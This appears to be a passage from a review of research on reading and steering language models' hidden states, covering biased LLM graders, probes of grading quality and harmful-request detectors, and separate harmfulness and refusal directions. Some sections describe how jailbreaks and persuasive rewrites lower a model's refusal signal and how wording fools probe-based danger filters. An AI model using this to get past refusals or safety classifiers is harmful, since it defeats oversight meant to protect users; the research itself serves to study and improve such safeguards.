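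Prompt wording can also cause errors. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed graders the same selections of story elements labeled either "your own selection" or "another language model". The first label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, while the real source of the selection made almost no difference. The effect was smaller for research proposals, and feasibility scores fell slightly. In contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports that revealing which model wrote each medical answer reduced self-preference by about 8%.

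An engineer could remove the labels from the prompt, but that wouldn't explain why they affect the score. A label might change a hidden state that represents quality, making that state wrong about the selection. Or it might leave that state alone and change another, about authorship, which also affects the score. Both would produce the same 0.43-point effect, and telling them apart would require reading the hidden states or intervening on them.

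## Studies that read verdicts from hidden states

A grader's score does not show which hidden states produced it, so some researchers ignore the score and read a verdict from the hidden states. In three recent studies, these verdicts usually agreed better with human judges, or with a stronger model, than the same models' prompted verdicts did. But a probe can do part of the grading itself, so the more a method learned from labelled examples, the less its results reveal about the hidden states.

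### Probes trained on another grader's scores

Very small models are usually poor graders when prompted. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models' hidden states still carry information about quality. They had Llama-3-8B write solutions to problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, scored each solution from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including logicality and fluency. The researchers then gave the same grading prompts to four small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and trained probes to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores from the small models' hidden states.

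They also converted the scores to yes-or-no labels for whether a solution earned at least a 4. Across the three problem sets and five aspects, Qwen3-1.7B's prompted verdicts had an average F1 score of 52 out of 100, and its probes averaged 81. On the logicality of MATH solutions, the figures were 51 and 84. The gap was smaller when Llama-3.1-8B judged how informative the MATH solutions were, with 87 for its prompted verdicts and 88 for the probe.

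A grader that called every solution poor without reading it would do almost as well as Qwen3-1.7B did when prompted. Li and colleagues balanced their data so that all five scores were equally common, so three-fifths of the solutions counted as poor. Such a grader would earn an F1 of 75 on the poor solutions and 0 on the good ones, which gives 0.6 × 75 = 45 when weighted by group size. The model's prompted verdicts therefore contained little information about DeepSeek-V3's scores, even though its hidden states contained a good deal.

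Balancing the data also left few examples. DeepSeek-V3 gave only 17 of the GSM8K solutions the lowest score for fluency, so the fluency probes had 85 solutions in all, with 17 for testing. Each test solution therefore changes the accuracy by about six percentage points. The researchers also reported the best combination of layers, classifier and method of averaging over tokens, and with so few examples some combinations will do well by luck.

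If DeepSeek-V3 overrated long solutions, a probe that detected length would look more accurate than it was. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one rating model may introduce bias. Such bias may not matter much to someone who only wants a cheaper way to get DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. When the researchers used Qwen3-1.7B's probes to select training examples for another model, the results were similar to those from DeepSeek-V3's selection.

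If the small model has a state that represents quality, that state should still be useful when the problems change. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes on one of two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, and tested them on the other. The F1 score for logicality fell from 73 to 27 on GSM8K and from 84 to 63 on MATH. They call the yes-or-no results comparable to those on familiar problems, but six of the ten scores were no higher than the 45 that a grader could get by calling everything poor.

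A misplaced threshold may explain some of these failures. A probe that labeled every solution good would score about 23, and two of the ten scores were 24 and 27. These probes may have ranked the new solutions fairly well but put nearly all of them on the same side of the threshold. A measure that depends only on the ranking would show whether they ranked the solutions well.

### Readings that need few labels or none

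The fewer numbers a method has to learn, the less of its success can come from fitting the labels. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, trained no probe at all. Their method, LAGER, uses the part of a model that turns its last hidden state into token probabilities, and applies it to the hidden state at every layer. Each layer l then gives a raw value zₗ(s) to each possible score s from 1 to 5. LAGER adds these values, with a weight wₗ for each layer, and converts the totals into probabilities and a mean score:

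z(s) = w₀z₀(s) + w₁z₁(s) + … + w_L z_L(s)

P(s) = exp(z(s)) / (exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(5)))

Suppose the only possible scores are 3 and 4. A middle layer gives them values of 2 and 1, and the last layer gives them 0 and 2. The last layer alone would put 88% of the probability on 4, for a mean score of 3.88. Weighting the two layers equally gives values of 1 and 1.5, so the probability of a 4 falls to 62% and the mean score to 3.62.

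If the weights are all equal, the method uses no labels. Lai and colleagues also tuned the weights on 1,000 human-scored answers from the HelpSteer collection, which meant learning 33 weights for Llama-3.1-8B. They then compared the method's scores with human scores on three collections using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank the answers in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The averages below cover all three collections, with and without written reasoning before the score.

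| Model | Most likely score, last layer | Mean score, last layer | Mean score, all layers equal | Mean score, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

For Mistral-Small-24B, most of the improvement came from using the mean score instead of the most likely one, which needs no access to the middle layers. The Llama models gained more from combining layers, and tuning the layer weights added almost nothing over equal weights. This is fairly good evidence that their hidden states already contained the information, in a form that the models' own output layers can convert into a score. The evidence from InternLM3-8B is less clear, because equal weights did worse than the last layer alone and the improvement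 appeared only after tuning.

Lai and colleagues also scored answers from one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, agreement with people was highest at roughly layers 20 to 30 and dropped at the top layer. They suggest that the top layer is specialized for predicting the next token and loses some of the detail about quality in earlier layers. The best layer varied between models and collections, so they combined layers instead of choosing one.

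Letting a model write out its reasoning before scoring sometimes closed the gap with LAGER. On HelpSteer, the correlation between Llama-3.1-8B's most likely score and human scores was 0.374 when the model answered immediately and 0.518 when it reasoned first. LAGER reached 0.515 without the reasoning. On BiGGen Bench, reasoning raised the correlation only from 0.273 to 0.390, while LAGER reached 0.482 without it. Prompted verdicts may therefore fall short partly because the model has to give a score immediately.

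Labels are also optional in the method of Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, which compares two texts instead of scoring one. The model reads both texts and then a sentence stating that Choice 1 is the better one. It also reads a copy in which the sentence names Choice 2. The researchers take the last layer's hidden state at the end of each version, h₁ and h₂, and subtract the average for that version, μ₁ or μ₂, to remove the effect of the words "1" and "2" themselves:

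d = (h₁ − μ₁) − (h₂ − μ₂)

Most of what the two versions share cancels out in d. One kind of probe learns from human verdicts which weighted sum of the numbers in d best predicts the preferred text. The other kind uses no verdicts. It finds the direction along which d varies most across comparisons, assuming that the largest remaining difference is whether the model agrees with the sentence. A small amount of outside information is still needed to determine which end of that direction means "better".

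On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers compared by people, both kinds of probe had F1 scores of roughly 0.8 and did better than prompting, though Maiya and colleagues show the size of the gap only in charts. The human judges agreed with one another 80% of the time. The researchers also tested six other datasets, three about the quality of summaries and stories and three about common sense, with models of 0.5 to 123 billion weights. Probes trained without labels beat the prompted verdicts for every model except the smallest. The comparison was fair to prompting because the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the model's probabilities for "1" and "2".

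Probes trained without labels also transferred better. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe fitted without labels to newspaper summaries had an F1 score of 0.99 when choosing the sensible ending of a short story, compared with 0.87 for one trained on human verdicts about the summaries. The directions found without labels were similar across most of the collections, while those learned from labels had almost nothing in common. Human labels apparently led the probes to pick up features specific to each collection. The shared direction may represent something broad, such as whether a statement is acceptable, since it worked less well on text quality (F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.77).

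Maiya and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary comparisons and tested them on ones written to mislead graders. Llama-3.1-70B's probes and its prompted verdicts both got worse, but the probes declined less on all but one type of misleading comparison. However, the researchers cite earlier findings that a prompt such as "You are a smart professor" can significantly change how well probes of this kind perform.

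### What a gap can mean

When a probe is much more accurate than the model's prompted verdict, the hidden states contain information about quality that the probe can turn into a verdict. That is encouraging for someone who plans to use the probe. But the model is probably not making full use of this information when it writes its reply, and the states behind the reply may track something else, which is a bad sign if the reply is what will be used. The probe's accuracy is then no evidence that the prompted grader's states match its task.

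Some gaps have a simpler explanation, which is that the probe learns the grading scale from its labels. Suppose a model's hidden state ranks solutions correctly but the model answers "5" for nearly all of them. A probe trained on DeepSeek-V3's labels learns where DeepSeek-V3 separates a 3 from a 4, so its F1 score can be much higher than that of the model's answers, even if it reads the same state that produced them. This may explain part of the gap in Li and colleagues' results. It cannot explain the gap in Lai and colleagues' results, because they used rank correlation, which does not depend on how generous a grader is. However, whole-number scores produce many ties, which lower the correlation for the model's most likely score.

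Maiya and colleagues raise another possibility, that their probe may detect whether the model accepts what it has just read, while a different state guides the choice itself. The probe reads the hidden state after the sentence has named a choice, whereas the prompted verdict comes from the state just before the model chooses. Removing the probe's direction from every layer changed the prompted verdict's F1 score by at most 0.03.

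A model's answers can also be more accurate than probes of its hidden states. Wang and colleagues, whose probes for malicious requests failed on unfamiliar collections, asked the same models whether each request was safe. Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 99.5% of the malicious requests in the HarmBench collection, whereas probes trained on its hidden states with other collections detected at most 29%. A failed probe therefore does not show that the model lacks the information, since the probe may have learned to detect something other than malice.

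Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness when asked directly. Their evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the prompted models had to separate openly malicious requests from everyday instructions, and a model that responded only to alarming wording might also do that well. Wang and colleagues tested only the probes on the harder cases, in which harmless requests resemble malicious ones.

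### Control tasks and baselines

A probe can succeed by learning the task from its own training data. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy might come from this. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from its hidden state. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is given a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing in the language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word goes with which label.

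Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that gets 90% on the real task and 85% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points. A simpler probe with 88% and 60% has a selectivity of 28 points, so its accuracy is better evidence about the model despite being slightly lower. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes and small neural networks were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the linear probes were much more selective, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

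A control task for a danger filter could assign arbitrary labels based on the first word of each request, so that requests beginning with "Write" count as dangerous and those beginning with "How" as harmless. A probe that learned these labels easily would be flexible enough to learn a great deal from its training labels. But a linear probe that responds to alarming wording could do badly on the arbitrary labels and still be accurate on the real ones, so high selectivity would not show that the filter's probe detects danger.

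Conditional probing, which Hewitt and three colleagues introduced in 2021, is better suited to that problem. It measures what the hidden state adds to a baseline that the researcher already understands. Let B be the baseline, such as the words of the request without their context, and let L be the loss of the best probe of a given type:

added information = L(B alone) − L(B together with h)

In the example of 1,000 requests, knowing the wording leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about danger. The wording state removes none of that uncertainty, while the noisy danger state removes about 0.21 bits. The two filters had the same accuracy, but conditional probing would distinguish them if the data included some requests whose wording was misleading.

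Recent studies often make a rougher comparison, testing a probe against a classifier that uses only the text. Wang and colleagues gave counts of words and short phrases to a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each count as if the counts were independent. It separated malicious from ordinary requests with 84% to 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine the words, were 94% to 98% accurate. Probes on the last layer were over 99% accurate, so probes could do nearly as well on these data without most of the model's computation.

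This kind of comparison is useful only if the baseline is good. Li and colleagues trained an older language model, RoBERTa, to predict the yes-or-no scores from the text. Its F1 scores were all between 43 and 47, about what it would get by calling every solution poor, so it had apparently learned almost nothing from the few examples available. This doesn't show that simple features of the text predict DeepSeek-V3's scores poorly. A classifier based on length or word counts would have been a more informative comparison.

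A probe can detect something the model never needed for its task, even when the probe adds information to a good baseline. Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed this in 2021 with models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In their training sets, a property such as tense was the same in every example, so it could not help with the decision. Probes could still recover the property from the trained models' hidden states. Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on text.

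A danger probe on a repurposed model may likewise detect information that the model did not use in its earlier tasks. On the selected-function view, the state would then not represent danger.

### Harmful requests in changed words

The most direct way to test whether a probe detects harm or wording is to change one and keep the other. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make malicious requests harmless by replacing the dangerous terms while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless rewrites so that they no longer followed the original phrasing. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and AdvBench, a set of malicious requests.

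| Model | Original malicious requests | Harmless rewrites, same phrasing | Harmless rewrites, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B's probe flagged about 79% of the harmless rewrites when they kept the original phrasing, but only 4% when the phrasing changed. The requests were harmless in both cases, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. Vocabulary mattered too, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which contain words such as "kill".

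These results are strong evidence against the probes, but weaker evidence against the hidden states. Few of the everyday instructions in the training data would have been phrased like the malicious requests, so a probe could get nearly everything right by detecting the phrasing. Some of the rewrites were also odd, such as asking how to make "a bread", because GPT-4o had to find harmless words that resembled the dangerous ones. To show that the states don't distinguish malicious requests from harmless ones, researchers would have to train probes on both kinds of request with the same phrasing and find that the probes still failed.

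Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a probe ranks requests. Suppose a probe gives malicious requests from a new collection scores of 0.2 to 0.4 and harmless ones scores below 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses every malicious request, even though it scores them all above the harmless ones. Similarly, a probe may have scored the originals higher than the rewrites, say 0.99 against 0.7, and still labelled both malicious. Researchers can measure the ranking with the AUC, which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen malicious request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

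In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), who work at the AI security company Zenity, used this measure with 13 collections of requests. They trained each probe on all but one collection and tested it on the one left out. Their probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 81% on HarmBench. Training on many more collections probably explains part of the gap between this and the 29% accuracy that Wang and colleagues found at best, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the AUC does not depend on where the threshold lies. Even by this measure, probes do worse on unfamiliar data. In an earlier study by Fomin, which the paper cites, the AUC was 8 to 16 points lower on unseen collections than on new examples from familiar ones.

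The main experiment added a short instruction after each request and read the hidden state at the end of the instruction. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to classify the request as malicious or benign raised the average AUC on unseen collections by 3.8 points, and on HarmBench from 81% to 91%. But asking it to classify the request as "A" or "B", without explaining either label, raised the average by 3.6 points. Adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean or an instruction to read carefully made almost no difference. Gemma-4-12B gained 3.1 points when asked to classify requests by length and 3.2 points when asked to classify them by malice. The gains for Qwen3.5-9B were small, perhaps because its probes were already close to the maximum.

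So naming the task in the prompt did little to make the states more informative about it, at least as measured by ranking. Naming the real classes did help the probes catch more malicious requests when the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms. David and Fomin argue that the "A" or "B" result can't come from attack-related words in the instruction, because the instruction contains none. But the probe could still respond to such words in the request itself, and they don't claim that it detects harmfulness.

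## Experiments that change hidden states

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Harding's criterion of use calls for interventions. Researchers change a hidden state, let the remaining layers run as usual, and see whether the verdict changes.

### Pushing, removing and swapping

Most interventions start by finding a direction in the hidden states. Suppose researchers record the hidden state at one layer for 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones. They subtract the average harmless state from the average dangerous state and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction v. The product h · v is the state's reading, meaning how far it lies along that direction. Researchers can change the reading in three ways:

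- Pushing, also called steering, adds a multiple of the direction to the state: h′ = h + αv.
- Removing sets the reading to zero: h′ = h − (h · v)v.
- Swapping gives one request the reading of another, whose state is g: h′ = h + (g · v − h · v)v.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and v is (1, 0). A harmless request has the state (−1, 4) and a dangerous one has (3, 2). Pushing the harmless request's state along v with α = 2 gives (1, 4), removing its reading along v gives (0, 4), and swapping in the dangerous request's reading gives (3, 4). If the model calls the harmless request dangerous after any of these changes, its later layers respond to the first number. If the verdict never changes, the later layers probably ignore that number, even though a probe could use it to tell the two requests apart.

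If pushing a hidden state along a direction changes the verdict, this shows that the direction can influence the model. Worse verdicts after the direction is removed suggest that the model normally depends on it. Because any large change might disturb a network, researchers also push along random directions for comparison. Pushing along a linear probe's own direction always changes the probe's sum, so the result is evidence about the language model only if the model's reply changes too.

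Sentiment was an early success for this method. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single unit came to track whether a review was favourable, although the training used no sentiment labels. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. In 2023 Curt Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction in newer language models, and removing it eliminated most of one model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. These experiments are good evidence that the models use these states, but weaker evidence that the states represent the reviewer's opinion, because favourable vocabulary usually accompanies a favourable opinion.

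### Bias directions in graders

Chae and colleagues found that labelling story elements as a grader's own selection raised the elements' scores, but they could not tell whether the label changed a state about quality or a separate state about authorship. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of similar cues on graders' internal states. Seven graders scored answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks on a scale of 1 to 10, then scored the same answers with cues added. There were seven types of cue, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version. One was a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, or that 87% had found it unhelpful. Others concerned the supposed author, the tone or the presence of citations.

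Unfavourable cues lowered every grader's average score, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the note about dissatisfied reviewers lowered scores the most, by 1.56 points on average. Favourable cues had much less effect, and some lowered scores instead of raising them. The note about satisfied reviewers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score on all nine benchmarks.

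Xu and colleagues count any such change as bias, since the answer's content stayed the same. But other people's opinions are some evidence of quality, and a human marker unsure about an answer might also mark it down after hearing that most reviewers disliked it. A lower score after bad reviews is therefore compatible with a state that represents quality. A lower score after good reviews is harder to explain this way.

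The researchers studied hidden states in three open models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. For each type of cue, they took cases in which the cue had clearly shifted the score, compared the states with and without it, and extracted a direction. Adding an unfavourable cue's direction to the state for an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score. Subtracting it from the state for an answer with the cue brought the score back close to its original value. Random directions of the same length had an effect at least an order of magnitude smaller.

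Another control, which tested the direction for the wrong cue, helps with the question that Chae and colleagues left open. Directions for different cues should be interchangeable if every cue acts by lowering a single state for quality, while the wrong cue's direction should do no more than a random one if each cue acts through an entirely separate state. The wrong direction moved scores 2 to 2.5 times less than the right one, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one. The cues therefore seem to act partly through their own states and partly through something they share, which could be a state for quality or just a step closer to the final score.

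In the same study, the graders' hidden states nearly always carried information about an unfavourable cue, but the cue changed the score only some of the time. A classifier reading the hidden states distinguished answers with the cue from unmarked ones with an AUC of about 0.97, even when the cue had not changed the score. Predicting whether the score would fall was harder. A linear classifier reached 0.82 on three benchmarks it had not been trained on, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text.

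Xu and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient to control the scores. They did not trace how a cue normally affects the score, so it might do so without using these directions.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, so an internal state that leads to refusal will usually be present when a request is dangerous. A danger filter could rely on that state without representing danger. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in the internal states of chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

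A chat model's prompt ends with a few fixed markers that follow the user's request and close the user's turn. Leaving out these markers reduced Llama 3's refusals of the same harmful requests from 96% to 59%. The researchers therefore compared the hidden state at the end of the request with the one at the end of the whole prompt.

The model's mistakes were the most useful cases. When the model accepted a harmful request, its state at the end of the request resembled its states for other harmful requests, but its state at the end of the prompt resembled its states for accepted requests. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request by subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They computed a refusal direction at the end of the prompt by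 comparing refused and accepted requests.

Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, refusal rates at the best layers were 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. Refusal rates alone could mislead an experimenter into concluding that both directions represented harm. The researchers therefore added a question after each request, asking whether it could cause harm and telling the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that judged a request harmful now had to answer "Certainly", which sounds like agreement, while "No", which sounds like a refusal, meant that the request was harmless. The table shows the general pattern.

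| Request | Change to the hidden states | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Shifts towards "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Certainly |

The refusal direction seems to represent giving a refusal, whatever the question. A filter that relied on it would probably repeat the chatbot's mistakes, flagging harmless requests that the chatbot refuses and missing harmful ones that it accepts.

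The two directions also help explain jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal reading while the harmfulness reading stayed high, so the information about harm was present but did not prevent the reply. Requests rewritten to sound persuasive sometimes lowered the harmfulness reading too. If that reading represents harm, the model misrepresented these requests.

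Zhao and colleagues built a filter from the harmfulness reading and tested it on requests that had misled the chat models. It correctly cleared 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused. These came from XSTest, which is full of alarming words, so the reading can't depend on vocabulary alone. But the filter missed 25% to 58% of the harmful requests that had got past the models through persuasive rewriting. Zhao and colleagues also derived their direction from collections, including AdvBench and Alpaca, that Wang and colleagues used for their probes, and those probes raised many false alarms because of how requests were phrased. The experiments separate harm from refusal quite convincingly, but the reading may still respond to other features that make a request sound harmful.

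### Williams's test for rival contents

Steering can show that a state affects a model's output without showing what the state represents. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which a language model answered questions about capital cities. To answer "Warsaw", the model added a particular vector to the state for "Poland" at certain layers. When the researchers added that vector to the state for "China", the model moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but it worked often enough to suggest that the model relies on the relation between these states. That relation could still correspond either to real capitals or to how writers pair the names of countries and cities.

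Williams proposes an experiment to determine whether a model exploits its hidden states' correspondence to the real capitals or to the statistics of text. The two have to differ for some countries, as they probably do for Australia. An experimenter adjusts the hidden states to correspond more closely to the real capitals and measures how much the model's performance improves, then starts again from the original states and does the same for the statistics of text. The model was exploiting whichever correspondence produces the greater improvement when strengthened. Weakening that correspondence should also reduce performance more than weakening the other.

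What counts as an improvement depends on what the model was trained to do. A base model improves when it produces more probable continuations, and a model trained to give true answers improves when more of its answers are true. If a base model first recalls a country's true capital and then adjusts for what writers tend to say, there should be a layer where making the hidden state match the truth more closely improves the model's predictions of text.

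In the closest existing experiment, Chen, Gan and colleagues trained probes in 2023 to read a city's latitude and longitude from the hidden states of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then changed the hidden state for a city so that the probe's reading moved closer to or further from the true coordinates, and asked the model which country the city was in. Moving the reading further away made the answers much worse, while moving it closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

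Williams argues that the researchers should have measured the probability of each answer rather than its truth, because both models had learned only to predict text. Williams also objects that they tested only the correspondence to real locations. To show that the models exploited it, they would have had to compare it with alternatives, such as the statistics of which place names occur together.

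Measuring truth may not have changed the result much, since the true country is also the most likely word after most city names. The lack of a test against a rival explanation is a more serious problem. Cities near Tokyo are mostly Japanese and appear in similar texts, so moving Tokyo's state away from its true coordinates probably also moves it away from other states associated with the word "Japan". Either change could have caused the worse answers.

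### Danger against alarming wording

The same test could be applied to a danger filter. The experimenter would make a hidden state follow danger more closely in one intervention and alarming wording more closely in another, then compare the gains in accuracy. But a filter succeeds by detecting danger, so the comparison can unfairly favour the first intervention.

In the earlier mix of 1,000 requests, danger and alarming wording go together in 900 cases. If a filter's verdict comes directly from a state that tracks wording, with errors in 10% of cases, the filter is right about 810 of those 900 requests. It is also right about 10 of the other 100, where an error about wording happens to give the correct verdict, for a total of 820. Making the state follow wording perfectly raises the total to 900, and making it follow danger perfectly raises it to 1,000. Following danger helps more even though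 the state originally tracked wording, because anything that feeds the correct answer into the verdict improves it.

A win for danger is therefore weak evidence when the state feeds directly into the verdict. A win for wording would be much stronger, because it would suggest that later layers are set up to receive information about wording and combine it with something else. In the base model that recalls real capitals, the winning candidate also differs from the property that defines success.

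Swapping states between real requests avoids the problem, because the experimenter never supplies the correct answer. The two requests in each pair should differ in how dangerous they are or in how alarming their wording is, but not both. If the swapped state determines the verdict, the two hypotheses make opposite predictions about whether the swap will change it.

| Request being judged | Source of the new state | Verdict if the state tracks danger | Verdict if the state tracks wording |
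|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plainly worded | Dangerous, plainly worded | Block | Allow |
| Harmless, plainly worded | Harmless, alarmingly worded | Allow | Block |
| Dangerous, alarmingly worded | Dangerous, plainly worded | Block | Allow |
| Dangerous, alarmingly worded | Harmless, alarmingly worded | Allow | Block |

A real filter would probably give mixed results, and the proportions would show how much the verdict depends on each property. The experiment would also need examples covering many kinds of danger and many ways of sounding alarming. With only a few, a state that tracked mentions of weapons could be mistaken for one that tracked danger.

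### Unnatural states

An intervention may put a model into a state that no real input would produce. In the two-number example, swapping turned (−1, 4) into (3, 4). If every real request with a high first number has a low second number, the later layers have never processed such a combination. Their response may then reveal little about how they handle ordinary requests.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often move hidden states outside their natural range. Some of these changes are harmless because the later layers ignore them. Others activate pathways that are normally dormant, which changes the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to its usual processing. Grant and colleagues reduce this risk by training the intervention with an added term that keeps the altered states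 closer to natural ones.

Xu and colleagues limited the strength of each change to the grader's hidden states so that at least 93% of its outputs were still valid. They also required the grader to keep ranking answers in much the same order. These checks rule out a grader that has broken down, but a valid score could still come from an unnatural state.

### Mappings that fit too much

Researchers often want to test a whole procedure rather than a single direction. In a causal abstraction, they write down an algorithm and look for a mapping between its variables and parts of the network's hidden states. If the mapping is good, replacing a variable's value should change the algorithm's answer in the same way that replacing the corresponding part of the hidden state changes the network's answer.

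This test is too easy to pass if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that some hidden state produces each possible answer. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, by working out the original inputs from the hidden states, calculating what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and selecting a hidden state that makes the network give that answer.

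Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a complicated enough mapping, Sutter and colleagues matched it almost perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. If danger and alarming wording always went together in a set of requests, the same method might match a filter equally well to an algorithm that checks for danger and to one that checks for alarming words.

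One reply is to restrict the mappings. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, hold that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of mappings, and that looser classes may allow too many claims about representation. They describe a network that learned to say whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, that is, whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. It didn't fit any grouping of individual neurons, but it did fit after a simple rotation of the hidden states. A rotation can perform little of the algorithm's computation, so this fit is better evidence about the network than a fit through an elaborate mapping would be.

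The choice of mapping class is hard to justify. Geiger and colleagues think it should depend on what researchers want from the explanation, and they emphasise prediction and generalisation. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to believe that a network stores the relevant information linearly. In one of their language models, the fit of a linear mapping improved roughly in step with the model's ability during training, whereas a complicated mapping fitted from the start. They find this suggestive but say they cannot formalise the intuition. Their complicated mapping also failed on names it had not been trained on, so testing on new inputs exposes at least some false fits.

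Linear mappings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how an intervention can join two directions that are unrelated in the model's normal processing, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. They imagine a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject in a number that nothing else uses, while another number controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

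Suppose these two numbers are (−3, −1) after "The man next to the counter" and (3, −1) after "The woman next to the counter", and that the verb becomes plural when the second number is above zero. Both sentences correctly continue with "is". Now the experimenter takes the "man" state and swaps in the "woman" state's reading along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The states differ by 6 in the first number, so the swap adds 3 to both numbers and turns (−3, −1) into (0, 2). The model then continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The model has no rule that gives female subjects a plural verb, although the result makes it look that way. The swap turned a difference in the first number into a change in the second.

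Sutter and colleagues found features of this kind in real language models, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. In one sentiment task, they could control whether a model treated a text as favourable by using a feature that distinguished texts about entertainment from texts about food. So a state that changes a model's sentiment judgement in an experiment may not represent sentiment.

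Their clearest check used arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a two-dimensional part of the hidden state that seemed to record whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Changing it could raise or lower the model's answer by ten. But when they removed it, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model did not normally depend on this part of the state, though it is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

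Directions calculated from averages, such as those for harmfulness and refusal, are less prone to this problem than directions found by searching for an effect on the output. Sutter and colleagues suspect it could still arise if a probe's direction happened to steer something unrelated. If a push or swap along a direction changes a danger filter's verdicts, removing that direction would be a useful next check. If the filter still classified new requests just as well, the experimenter would have found a way to control its verdicts, but not the state it normally uses to reach them.

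## Experiments that compare training histories

Intervening on a finished model can show that a hidden state affects the verdict, but not why training produced or kept that state. On the selected-function view, what the state represents depends on this training history. Researchers can study the history by comparing copies of a model saved during training, comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, or giving different models the same new training.

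### Program states during prediction training

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) followed one model through prediction training. The model learned to write programs in Karel, a teaching language whose commands move a robot around a grid and make it pick up or put down markers. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of grids, followed by a program that turned the first grid of every pair into the second. The examples did not include the robot's position between commands.

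Most of the model's improvement came in the final quarter of training. During the first half it produced repetitive programs, about 10% of them correct. Over the next quarter its programs became more varied and accuracy reached 25%. By the end of training it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

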